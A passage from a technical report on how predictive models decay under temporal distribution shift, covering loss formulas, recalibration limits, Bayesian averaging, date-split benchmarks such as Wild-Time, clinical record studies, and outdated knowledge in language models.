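The slope is positive if q − p and 1/2 − p have the same sign. So the last steps towards a perfect fit raise the later loss when something rare in training becomes more common, or something common becomes rarer. They lower it when something rare becomes even rarer, or something common becomes even more common.

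For one connection in the data, p = 0.0014 and q = 0.185, so the slope is

> (0.1836 × 0.4986) / (0.0014 × 0.9986) ≈ 65.5.

(The paper gives 65.6, probably because it used unrounded frequencies.) This slope applies only at the end of the path. Over the last hundredth of the path, the prediction falls from 0.0064 to 0.0014, which lowers the loss per case by 0.003 nats in the training period and raises it by 0.277 nats in the later one. The later loss is lowest about 63% of the way along, where the prediction is 0.185.

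Real training doesn't follow a straight path, and a network has many elements, some of which move in the harmless direction. The formula therefore shows where a closer fit does harm, but it doesn't prove that the total loss in the next period will rise.

The later loss did not rise in DiGress, an earlier graph generator from a second model family. During 32,000 steps of training on the same data, its in-period loss fell from 187.4 to 145.3 nats, and its later loss also fell slightly, from 312.8 to 302.0. The power law failed the test set in advance, with an R² of 0.30.

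Their explanation is that DiGress barely sharpened its predictions. Its in-period loss improved by a factor of only 1.29, which they attribute to a design that keeps its predictions closer to the overall frequencies. This explanation is consistent with the formula, but it rests on a single run, and other differences between the models could account for the result. A better test would vary how confident one model becomes while keeping its design fixed.

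### Correcting the model from past observations

Someone who uses the model will see the later period arrive snapshot by snapshot, so it seems natural to measure the new frequencies and adjust the predictions. Li and colleagues show what limits this approach. Let q_t be an element's true frequency at time t, and let q̂_t be an estimate that uses only earlier observations. Then

> E[(q_t − q̂_t)²] ≥ E[Var(q_t | past observations)].

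The right-hand side is the variation in q_t that the past leaves unexplained. Even the best possible estimate, the average value of q_t given the past, has this much error. The expected divergence is at least twice this quantity.

One could also extrapolate, by assuming that the last change will repeat. Suppose that changes from one time to the next have mean μ and variance v, and that successive changes have correlation ρ. Trusting the last observation gives a mean squared error of v + μ², and extrapolating gives 2v(1 − ρ). Extrapolation is therefore better only if

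> μ² > v(1 − 2ρ).

Without a trend, μ is zero, and extrapolation beats trusting the last observation only if the correlation between successive changes exceeds 1/2. In five tests, the measured correlations were between −0.29 and −0.11, so a decrease tended to follow an increase. Extrapolation had 1.27 to 1.51 times the error of trusting the last observation. The time scale matters somewhat, since extrapolation did better in at least one test when the record was divided into 10 windows instead of 30.

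An oracle correction, which uses the later period's true frequencies, reduced the error in the generated frequencies from 0.092 to 0.037, or by 60%. The best correction based on past observations achieved only 5.7% of the oracle's gain, and using a longer history didn't help.

The 5.7% doesn't quite match the results elsewhere in the paper, where the correction lowered the error from 0.102 to 0.088 and the oracle reached 0.047. That would be about 25% of the oracle's gain. By either figure, the correction missed most of that gain. A further 200 steps of training on recent data did less well than the simple correction, with an error of 0.097.

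Li and colleagues conclude that the correction had reached the theoretical limit. Their evidence is that frequencies changed by 0.069 on average between adjacent windows, which is large compared with the total error of 0.102. But 0.069 is the error from predicting that each frequency will stay at its last observed value, and a better forecast might have a smaller error. Using the correlation ρ between successive changes would help only a little, since it would reduce the squared error by a fraction ρ², which is at most 8% here.

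### Drift with and without a trend

The bound holds for every kind of drift, but it matters little when the past predicts the present well. In a hypothetical example, a cue loses an average of three percentage points of accuracy a year, with a standard deviation of one point and no correlation between successive changes. Predicting that accuracy will stay at last year's level gives a mean squared error of 10, while predicting that last year's change will repeat gives 2. Li and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to drift that has no trend, tends to reverse itself and is fast relative to the time between observations.

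*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in predicting clicks on advertisements, where calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training. In one test, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth.

By contrast, severe tooth loss in the United States fell from 20.2% of survey respondents in 2016 to 16.3% in 2024. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, tested a 2016 model on later surveys. Actual cases fell from 101% of the predicted number to 79%, while the model's ability to rank people by risk declined only slightly. Updating the model's overall rate using the previous survey would probably have removed much of this error. Similarly, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* describes how the surgical risk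 score EuroSCORE became outdated because patient outcomes improved rapidly. Developers now update QRISK, a risk score for heart disease and stroke, every year.

Both patterns can occur in one dataset. In Liberski and colleagues' data, the association with death changed significantly for 22 of 48 patient characteristics, but only the association for cancer moved in the same direction throughout.

### Whether averaging over models prevents the problem

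A natural reply is that the real mistake is to choose a single set of parameters. Bayesian model averaging keeps every candidate and weights it by its prior probability times the likelihood of the training data:

> P(y | x, data) = Σₖ P(y | x, model k) P(model k | data).

Averaging the predictions of several models works well if the models fit the training data equally well but disagree about new cases. Suppose that every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. For a picture of a cow on sand, a model of the animal's shape gives "cow" a probability of 99%, and a model of the background gives it 1%. With equal weights, the average is 50% and the loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 4.605 nats for the background model alone.

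Ensembles, which average separately trained networks, can have a similar benefit. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, added 32 coloured patches to pictures of digits. Each patch's colour matched the digit perfectly in training, but in testing each patch had an 80% chance of taking a random colour. A single network was right 49.3% of the time and an ensemble of 16 was right 64.9%, because different networks relied on different patches. When all the patches shared one colour, the networks made the same mistakes, and the ensemble did no better than a single network (27.8% against 27.9%).

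Bayesian averaging doesn't help when the training data strongly favour the old relation. With 1,000 yearbook portraits, the likelihood favours the model that uses hairstyle over the clothing-only model by about 10¹²⁴ to 1. Unless the prior favoured the clothing-only model almost as strongly, the Bayesian average is practically identical to the maximum likelihood model. Even 100 portraits give odds of about 10¹² to 1.

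If no candidate is exactly right, the posterior (the weights after seeing the data) settles on the same closest fit as maximum likelihood, and more data generally doesn't help (reviewed in Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*). A popular remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which makes the posterior less certain. In the yearbook example, a power of 0.1 would still leave odds of about 10¹² to 1 with 1,000 portraits.

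The weights can also favour one candidate far too strongly when the candidates are equally bad. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) illustrates this with a model that allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the data come from a fair coin, both are equally wrong, yet 55 heads in 100 tosses would favour 0.8 by 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends checking a fitted model against data for this kind of reason. In the yearbook example, though, checking against data from the training period would find nothing wrong, because the model describes that period correctly. Unusual new inputs don't change the weights either, because the classical Bayesian posterior depends only on the training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains this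 limitation and proposes an extension that also takes the new inputs into account.

Averaging can even do harm when many hypotheses fit equally well. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) compared a close approximation to the full Bayesian average with a single network trained to maximise the likelihood times the prior. The average did better on ordinary photographs, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

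Pictures of digits whose corner pixels are always black illustrate the cause. The weights on those pixels have no effect on predictions during training, so the Bayesian average includes random values for them. If noise later brightens the corners, these weights distort the predictions. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids the problem by pushing these weights towards zero, as does an ensemble of networks trained this way. Averaging over hypotheses that fit the training data equally well therefore helps only if the prior favours those that make sensible predictions outside that data.

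More recent tests of ensembles under shift have had mixed results. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles reduced miscalibration under heavy cloud, but much of it remained. A method based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy.

A Bayesian forecaster can do better by including the possibility of change among the hypotheses. Suppose the forecaster assumes a one in five chance that fashion reverses, which would cut the hairstyle's accuracy from 90% to 10%. The hairstyle then has a 74% chance of pointing the right way in a new portrait. Predicting with that figure gives an expected loss of 0.471 nats, compared with 0.560 for the old model. As before, the one in five estimate may have to come from outside the training data, for example from how quickly hairstyles changed in earlier decades.

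## Benchmarks that train on the past and test on the future

Researchers measure how much a model's performance drops over time by training it on data up to some date and testing it on later data. The drop is easy to measure, but finding its cause takes further experiments, which few studies have run.

### Wild-Time

Yao and colleagues released Wild-Time, the benchmark behind the portrait example, in 2022, and later studies still use it as a reference point. It has five datasets and six tasks, because two of the tasks use the same hospital records. For each task, the researchers chose a split date and trained models on the data from before it, holding out 10% or 20% of those examples to measure in-period performance.

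The table gives the scores for ERM, averaged over three runs. The score for predicting deaths in hospital is the AUROC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing would score 50%. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Training years | Test years | In-period | Later | Later, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
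| Portrait: boy or girl | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 97.99% | 79.50% | 94.57% |
| Satellite image: 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 58.07% | 54.07% | 57.80% |
| Hospital codes: readmission within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 73.00% | 61.33% | 57.18% |
| Hospital codes: death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 90.89% | 72.89% | 91.00% |
| HuffPost headline: 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 79.40% | 70.42% | 78.11% |
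| Title of a paper on arXiv: 172 subjects | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 53.78% | 45.94% | 52.12% |

(The satellite dates follow the paper's counts of examples, since its main text gives a later split.)

The drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% if each is expressed as a share of the in-period score. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, which matches neither figure.

These drops are probably larger than typical ones. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial drop, and they set each split date by trying a range of dates and keeping the one with the widest gap. However, they left out a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to their targets because its drop was too sudden. The correlation between predicted and measured binding in that dataset was 0.357 for a model trained on 2013–2016 and tested on 2017–2020, compared with 0.724 for one trained on all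 years.

The last column of the table tests whether the later examples are simply harder. Training on all years recovered most or all of the lost performance on five tasks, which suggests the later examples are not harder. But the test set contains every example from the later years, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers kept those examples out of the training data. If they didn't, the models had already seen many of the answers. On readmission, training on all years lowered the accuracy further. Later readmissions may be harder to predict, or the result may reflect variation between runs.

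Performance also didn't fall steadily with time. Models did better on the portraits from the early 1990s than on those from the early 1980s, although the 1990s are further from the training period.

### Time windows as environments

Invariance methods, such as invariant risk minimization, need data divided into environments, but a stream of dated examples has no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues therefore slid a fixed-length window along the training period and treated the data in each window as an environment. With T dates and windows of length L, this gives T − L + 1 overlapping environments, so seven years of data and three-year windows would give five.

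Most of these methods failed to beat ERM. Invariant risk minimization scored 45.00% on later satellite images, 9 points below ERM, and 35.75% on later paper titles, 10 points below. Four invariance methods did beat ERM on mortality, scoring between 76.2% and 78.0% compared with 72.9%. However, ERM's score had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs, so gains of 3 to 5 points could easily be luck. One method that blends pairs of training examples with the same label also beat ERM on the portraits, 83.65% to 79.50%, but this difference was also within the variation between runs.

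A likely reason for the poor results is that a cue can hold throughout the training period and fail only afterwards. Such a cue looks stable however the training period is divided into windows. The hospital records gave the methods especially little information about change over time, because their dates are known only to within three years and the training period spans just two of these three-year blocks.

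Updating a model year by year, so that it trains on the most recent data last, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. It raised accuracy on later paper titles from 45.94% to 50.31%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost on later data, but it lowered the mortality prediction score from 72.89% to 63.37%.

### Drift matrices

A single split date gives a single number, which depends heavily on the date. In their study from July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti instead trained a new model for every cutoff year i, on all the data up to that year, and tested it on every year j. The scores form a drift matrix M, with a row for each cutoff and a column for each test year. They summarise it by two averages:

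> in-period score = average of M_ii over all i
>
> later score = average of M_ij over all pairs with j > i.

Their measure of decay is the difference between the two.

For the portraits, they compared 12 models trained from scratch with 9 pretrained image encoders, in which they trained only a new final layer. The models trained from scratch came from four families, each in three sizes. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Convolutional networks detect the same local patterns across the whole image, and residual networks are convolutional networks with extra connections that make deep versions easier to train. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and learn how to relate them.

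The table shows some of the results. The in-period figures are the later accuracy plus the published drop. Guessing would score 50%, and the last column shows the share of each model's advantage over guessing that it lost in later years.

| Model | In-period accuracy | Later accuracy | Points lost | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
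| Large residual network | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
| Large MLP | 84.9% | 72.7% | 12.2 | 35% |
| Small MLP | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| ConvNeXt (frozen) | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| DINOv3 (frozen) | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate within its period are also the first to lose their meaning. The convolutional and residual networks lost about twice as many points of accuracy as the small MLP, which fits this conclusion. But the convolutional networks were still the most accurate in later years, by a wide margin. The small MLP also had much less accuracy to lose, because it started only 19 points above guessing. It lost a slightly larger share of that advantage than the convolutional network lost of its own.

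Model size also matters. The medium and large MLPs lost more than 12 points, although they have no more built-in spatial structure than the small one. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the capacity of the model families, so they can't fully separate the effects of architecture and size. They also call their analysis descriptive because they did not isolate the cues responsible.

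The later-period average also gives more weight to models with early cutoffs, because they have more later years to be tested on. With 104 years of portraits, models from the earlier half of the cutoffs make up half of the in-period average but 75% of the later-period average. Those models had the least training data, so part of the measured decay probably comes from small training sets instead of the passage of time. For the first cutoff, 1905, every in-period accuracy is a multiple of 10%, which suggests that the test used about ten portraits.

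Looking at one cutoff at a time avoids this problem and changes the ranking. With a cutoff of 1944, the frozen encoders lost an average of 21.4 points and the convolutional networks lost 16.7. With a cutoff of 1978, every family did better on later years than on 1978 itself, and the convolutional networks gained 5.3 points. Portraits from 1978 may just be unusually hard, perhaps because many boys wore long hair then.

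### Reviews and research papers

The same study also tested models that predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. Error was measured as squared error, with each of the five ratings weighted equally. Networks that ignore word order had an error of about 0.76 within the training period, which rose by between 0.075 and 0.089 in later periods. Recurrent networks, which read the words in sequence, fitted the training period better, with errors as low as 0.68, but their errors rose by up to 0.128.

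On average, the networks that fit better still had lower error on later reviews. The smallest recurrent network had a later error of 0.797, compared with 0.834 to 0.848 for the networks that ignore word order. The ranking reversed for models trained only on the first half of 2014, where the recurrent networks averaged 1.10 on later reviews and the simpler networks averaged 0.99. This is some evidence for the trade-off, but ordinary overfitting to such a small training set could have the same effect.

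No such trade-off appeared when models sorted research papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subject areas. The four model families trained for the task had almost the same in-period AUROC, between 97.2% and 98.1%, and lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points on later papers. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the pretrained text encoder that all these models share, which already represents a paper's topic well. The encoder also makes the date split less clean. It dates from 2019, so a classifier with a cutoff of 2005 may use features learned from text written long after then.

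### Medical records

The cause of a drop in performance is easiest to see in hospital data, where a change can have an exact date. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues studied 21,877 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Their models used data from the first 24 hours of each stay to predict whether the patient would die in intensive care and whether the stay would exceed three days.

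In 2008 the hospital replaced its record system, and the new system used different codes for every measurement. Heart rate, for example, went from code 211 to code 220045, so a model trained on the old codes received no heart rate for later patients. Even when models were retrained for each test year on all the data from earlier years, the AUROC of a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) fell by as much as 0.29 for predicting mortality and 0.10 for predicting length of stay, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

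The researchers then used expert knowledge to group the 181 coded measurements into 68 clinical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate fed the same input. The largest drops shrank to 0.06 and 0.03. Since the patients, the dates and the type of model were unchanged, the new codes must have caused most of the original loss. Having fewer inputs is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself, because when the researchers compressed the raw data to 68 dimensions by a purely statistical method, the models did worse than those given the raw codes.

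The models failed mainly because they no longer received measurements in a form they could use, not because of any medical change. A fast heart rate presumably meant much the same in 2009 as in 2007. A kind of spurious correlation may also have contributed, because the inputs recorded whether staff had taken each measurement. Under the old system, a missing measurement could be informative, for example because doctors order fewer tests for healthier patients. After 2008, every old code was missing for every patient, which made its absence an unstable feature by this report's definition.

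Retraining on all past data didn't solve the problem quickly, probably because records with the old codes still dominated the training set. Only one model, a recurrent network designed to handle missing values, began to recover after about two years of new data.

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, studied intensive care at the same hospital from 2008 to 2019, using only records from the new system. They trained networks on patients from 2008–2010 and, for each later three-year group of patients, compared them with networks trained on that group. The largest drop in AUROC was 0.090, for predicting sepsis in 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101). The researchers applied the Sepsis-3 criteria to all years, so the switch from Sepsis-2 can't explain this drop. But doctors may have changed how often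 they order the tests that the criteria depend on.

The study illustrates such a drop with 100 new patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, and an alarm threshold of 10% risk. If the old model performed as well as it did in its own period, it would miss 4 cases and raise 25 false alarms. In 2017–2019 it would miss 5 cases and raise 32 false alarms. A model trained on 2008–2016 data would miss 3 cases and raise 29 false alarms. Invariance methods trained on the same years did about as well as ERM.

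Mortality prediction hardly suffered in this study, while in Wild-Time its AUROC fell by 18 points. Both studies used the same hospital database, but Wild-Time used only diagnosis and treatment codes as inputs, while Guo and colleagues also included laboratory results, prescriptions and bedside measurements. American hospitals moved to a new edition of the diagnosis codes in October 2015, in the middle of Wild-Time's test period, which may have contributed to its larger drop. The studies also differ in which patients they include and how they define the outcome, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. But the contrast suggests that how quickly a model becomes outdated depends a good deal on its inputs.

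Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) list other changes in hospitals, including changes in data collection policies and in the mix of patients and diseases. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023) cites a widely used sepsis model that the software company Epic developed on data from 2013–2015. On 2018–2019 data from Michigan Medicine, the model performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms. In the paper's own experiments, pretraining on large numbers of health records reduced the decline in performance. On tasks where performance declined, the AUROC fell by an average of 3% over five to nine years for a pretrained model and by 7% for a logistic regression on counts of medical events.

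Some recent clinical papers report little or no loss. *XChondNet* (2026) describes a model for diagnosing cartilage tumours that reached an AUROC of 97.23% on cases from 2023–2024 after training on cases from 2017–2022. Other claims of stability are based on very little data. *A multimodal deep learning model for predicting impending rupture* (2026) calls its model robust to drift because the AUROC was 0.881 on 13 older cases and 0.875 on 17 newer ones. The confidence intervals are 0.600–1.000 and 0.571–1.000, so even a severe decline could have gone unnoticed.

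### Tabular data

Medical records are one kind of tabular data, where each example is a row of named values. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on 10 real and 8 synthetic tables with dates. The researchers picked three split dates at random for each table, which avoids favoring the widest gap as Wild-Time does, though they still chose tables with shifts. On the real tables, the AUROC of CatBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, fell from 0.856 on data from the training period to 0.794 on later data.

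Their own model is a network pretrained on about 30 million synthetic tables in which the causal relations between columns drift over time. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the later rows directly. On the synthetic test tables, it reached an AUROC of 0.844 on later rows, compared with 0.749 for the best other method. On the real tables, the gain was only 0.002, from 0.820 to 0.822. The synthetic test tables generally had stronger shifts, and real changes may also be harder to extrapolate. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error on later real data falling from 0.083 to 0.062.

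Discarding old data also made predictions worse in this comparison. When CatBoost trained only on the most recent period before the split, its AUROC on later data was 0.752, about 0.04 lower than when it trained on all periods. The recent examples may well have been more relevant, but there were too few of them.

### What a drop in performance proves

A drop in performance on the future test data shows that something changed, but not that the model relied on an unstable feature. The outcome, the inputs or the difficulty of the cases may have changed instead.

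Comparing the old model with one trained on later data helps to separate these explanations. Let L_P and L_Q be the average loss on held-out data from the training period and the later period. Then

> L_Q(old) − L_P(old) = [L_Q(new) − L_P(old)] + [L_Q(old) − L_Q(new)].

L_P and L_Q are the losses on the earlier and later periods, and the old and new models are trained on those periods respectively. The difference L_Q(new) − L_P(old) measures how much harder the later period is to predict than the earlier one, when each model is tested on the period it was trained on. The difference L_Q(old) − L_Q(new) measures how much using the outdated model increases the loss on the later period. If the new model has too little training data, its own loss will be higher and the second difference will understate this increase.

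Guo and colleagues made this comparison, and Yao and colleagues attempted it by training on all years. A drift matrix also contains the numbers needed to make it. The performance lost by using an outdated model from year i on test year j is M_jj − M_ij, which compares two models on the same portraits. Holzinger and Colletti instead base their measure of decay on M_ii and M_ij, which compares one model on different portraits, so it mixes the effect of the model's age with differences in difficulty between years.

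Even if the model is clearly outdated, the change may lie in the mix of inputs or in the relation between inputs and outcome. The density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) can separate the two:

> L_Q − L_P = [E_P(w · loss) − E_P(loss)] + [E_Q(loss) − E_P(w · loss)].

The quantity E_P(w · loss) is the loss the model would have if inputs appeared as often as they do later but kept their old relation to the outcome. In the yearbook example with a complete reversal of fashion, the loss rises from 0.277 to 1.695 nats. Clothing and hairstyle conflict more often in the later period, which alone would raise the loss to 0.440. The other 1.255 nats come from the change in how hairstyle relates to the outcome. Li and colleagues made a similar calculation for the email networks described earlier, but none of the date-split benchmarks in this section includes one. The method can't be used when later inputs never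 occurred in training, as with the new hospital codes.

A change in P(Y | X) doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, because P(Y | X) also changes when, for example, a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis. One can remove the suspected feature and retrain to tell these cases apart. If the model relied on an unstable feature, the retrained model should do worse on data from the training period but better on later data, as in the yearbook example when a model uses only the clothing. If the outcome was redefined, removing a feature will generally not restore the lost performance. Nestor and colleagues came closest to this test, although they replaced the codes instead of removing them.

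Removing an input can miss a shortcut if other inputs carry the same information. Researchers can get around this by planting an unstable feature whose behaviour they control. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, did so with intensive-care data, using regions rather than time periods as environments. They added an artificial input that copied the correct label, with errors at a chosen rate. In one version, the error rate was 0%, 10% and 20% in the three training environments and 90% in the test environment. Invariance methods did somewhat better than ERM, but only when the planted correlation was strong. Experiments like this can show that a model uses a shortcut when one exists, but not how common such shortcuts are in real records.

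Another approach is to check whether the association between each feature and the outcome has changed. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, did this for a laboratory assay that disrupted gene activity with CRISPR-Cas13d, which targets RNA rather than DNA. A linear model predicted a score for how strongly each gene transcript responded, using gene activity on day 2. The rank correlation between predictions and scores was 0.442 on held-out transcripts and 0.399 when the model was trained on a different cell line. It was only 0.008 when the model received activity from day 7. The associations between features and scores had also changed sharply, and the researchers conclude that the relation had drifted.

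But the score is itself based on the difference between day 7 and day 2. If x₂ and x₇ are a transcript's activity on the two days, with equal variance v and correlation r, and the score is y = x₇ − x₂, then

> Cov(x₂, y) = −v(1 − r) and Cov(x₇, y) = +v(1 − r).

The association changes sign because of how the score is defined, without any change in the biology. The real score is probably more complicated, since this formula predicts a negative correlation on day 7 and the measured one was close to zero. Shoeibi and colleagues also found the same pattern after recomputing the scores another way. Still, some of the apparent drift may come from the definition.

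A direct test on the yearbook portraits would be to cover the hair in every picture, retrain the model, and see whether it did worse on the training decades and better on later ones. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Holzinger and Colletti report such a test.

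## Language models trained on dated text

Developers train language models by maximum likelihood on text written over many years. The model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, and the log-likelihood of a document w₁, …, wₙ is the sum

> log p_θ(w₁, …, wₙ) = Σᵢ log p_θ(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁).

Each position in the text is a training example, with the preceding tokens as the input x and the next token as the outcome y. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average log loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

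### Averaging over periods

Training usually ignores when each document was written. Let t be the year of writing. With unlimited data, the best predictions for a model that isn't told the year are

> P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) P(y | x, t).

The weight P(t | x) is the share of the prompt's occurrences that come from year t. It depends on how much text the year contributes and on how often people wrote those words that year.

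In an invented example, a model is trained on five years of text in which the prompt "The head of the agency is" is always followed by the current head's name. Ames ran the agency for the first four years, and Boyd took over at the start of the fifth. The five years supply 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of the prompt's occurrences, so the model gives Ames a probability of 70% and Boyd 30%. Boyd would be the more likely answer only if the fifth year supplied more than half of the occurrences. As it is, the model names Ames, who had already left when the data ended. More training won't fix this, because these probabilities already maximize the likelihood.

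The wording of the prompt can change the answer. Suppose the prompt also mentions a new law, in a phrase that is six times as common in the fifth year as in the others. The fifth year's weight rises to 1.8/2.5, or 72%, and the model names Boyd. Maximum likelihood training rewards a model for using such clues to the date. Zhao and Zhu (2026) show in *Specialists Learn Faster* that knowing the year reduces the lowest possible loss by the conditional mutual information I(Y; T | X), which is 0.611 nats in the original example.

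Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, called the problem "averaging" and found signs of it in T5, a Google language model that they trained further on news from 2010–2018. Without dates, the model named Michael Bloomberg as mayor of New York for 2016, two years after he left office. It also named Theresa May as British prime minister for 2011, five years before she took the job. The model gives the answer that the most text supports, which is often but not always the older one.

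*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model implicitly treats as the present. It gives the model prompts such as "In 2021 there" and compares the probabilities of past, present and future verbs. It tests eight open models whose training data ended between 2020 and 2023. The implied year matched the final year of the data for three models, was one year earlier for three, and was two years earlier for two.

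### Facts, language and associations

Training on text from one period can cause a model to make errors about the next in three ways, only one of which involves a spurious correlation as this report defines the term.

If Boyd leaves in the sixth year, the same prompt has a new correct answer, which the model cannot learn from the prompt or the training data. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of wrong answer. In the first, the model names a person who had left before the training data ended, as in the averaging example. In the second, it names the person who held the post when the data ended but has since been replaced. Better training on the same data could prevent the first kind of error but not the second.

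Language changes too, as people adopt new words, topics and styles. Most of this change is covariate shift, although a familiar word can also gain a new meaning.

The remaining possibility is that some feature of the text was associated with a label only in the training years. In 2015, an American politician who attacked the president on Twitter was probably a Republican, and in 2020 probably a Democrat. The rest of the tweet, such as a position on taxes, may still show the author's party. A model that relied on the attack to predict the party would have learned a spurious correlation.

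### Early measurements

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) compared two language models on news and scientific abstracts from 2018–2019. One model's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included text from the test years. Both models were trained on the same amount of text and tested on the same documents. The older model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, where the difference in log loss was 0.149 nats per word. This difference grew as the test text got further from the training period.

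The older model's performance worsened most on names and numbers, and it worsened faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Its perplexity was 110 on words that were new or had become much more common, compared with 22 on all words. These results suggest changes in facts and language. They provide little evidence about short-lived associations, because a rise in loss on ordinary text combines all three effects.

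Style alone can strongly affect likelihood. *Chronologic* (2026) tests models on period text, and the best likelihood scores came from Talkie 1930, a model trained on text from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Models trained mainly on modern text could do worse than random guessing on some multiple-choice questions, because they assigned higher probability to answers in a modern style than to the authentic ones. A model can therefore have a higher loss on text from another period without lacking the facts.

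Classification tasks give better evidence about associations. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of temporal misalignment, where the pretraining text, the labelled examples for fine-tuning and the test data come from different periods. One task was to identify an American politician's party from a single tweet. The table shows F1, a score that combines missed cases with false alarms, for versions of the language model GPT-2.

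| Year of labelled tweets | Extra pretraining on 2020 tweets | Score on 2015 tweets | Score on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | No | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2015 | Yes | 90.9 | 50.8 |
| 2020 | No | 45.8 | 78.0 |
| 2020 | Yes | 44.2 | 78.3 |

A score of 48.4 is about what guessing between two parties would give. Label shift might explain part of the drop, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. But label shift alone would have kept the score near 90, because it doesn't change the model's accuracy within each party. The content of each party's tweets must also have changed.

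Unfamiliar language doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Extra pretraining on unlabelled 2020 tweets exposed the model to plenty of the new vocabulary, but recovered only 2.4 points of the 29.6-point gap between training on old labels and training on new ones. This fits the idea that cues such as attacks on the president had come to indicate the other party, but doesn't prove it, because a model may also need labels to learn which party uses a new word. Luu and colleagues consider the two kinds of change hard to separate and didn't try to.

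The speed of decline depended on the task. Models that identified which of three news outlets had published an article lost about 5.5 points for each year between the training and test data. The researchers had balanced the outlets, so label shift wasn't involved. Models that predicted the star rating of a restaurant review lost only 0.3 points a year. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) later replicated the fine-tuning results.

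In computer-science abstracts, by contrast, nearly all the benefit of extra pretraining came from seeing more scientific text, whatever its date. The task was to classify the scientific terms in abstracts from 2010–2016, using labels from before 2000. Pretraining on recent papers raised the score from 57.2 to 66.8, and pretraining on papers from before 2000 raised it to 66.4.

### Giving the model a date

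One response to averaging is to give the model t so that it can learn P(y | x, t) directly. Dhingra and colleagues put a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each training example. They also trained a separate model for each year, and one model on all years without dates. The table shows how the models performed on later news and on questions whose answers change over time.

| Model | Perplexity on 2019–2020 news | F1 on changing facts, 2019–2020 |
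|---|---|---|
| All years, no date | 14.4 | 19.8 |
| 2018 only | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| All years, with date | 13.6 | 22.2 |

The model trained only on 2018 text was better than the undated model on changing facts but much worse at predicting news text. Training on a single year avoids conflicting answers but provides less text for learning everything else. Adding the date avoided most of this trade-off. None of the models predicted the facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better because it carried the latest answers forward when they were still correct.

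*TiMoE* (2025) trains separate parts of a model on text from different periods and turns off any part trained on text from after the question's date. It scored about 3% higher than models of similar size on time-sensitive questions and gave fewer outdated answers.

The order of the training data can also reduce averaging. Zhao and Zhu trained models on invented biographies in which people changed jobs over the years. When each person's records were in chronological order, neighbouring records usually agreed, so knowing the year hardly lowered the loss. These models performed best on the most recent records and poorly on earlier years. When the records were shuffled, the models needed the year to tell conflicting answers apart, and they learned to use it.

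They then trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, further on a mixture of shuffled older records and recent records in chronological order. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. The new text contained the current facts, so not all of this gain comes from the ordering.

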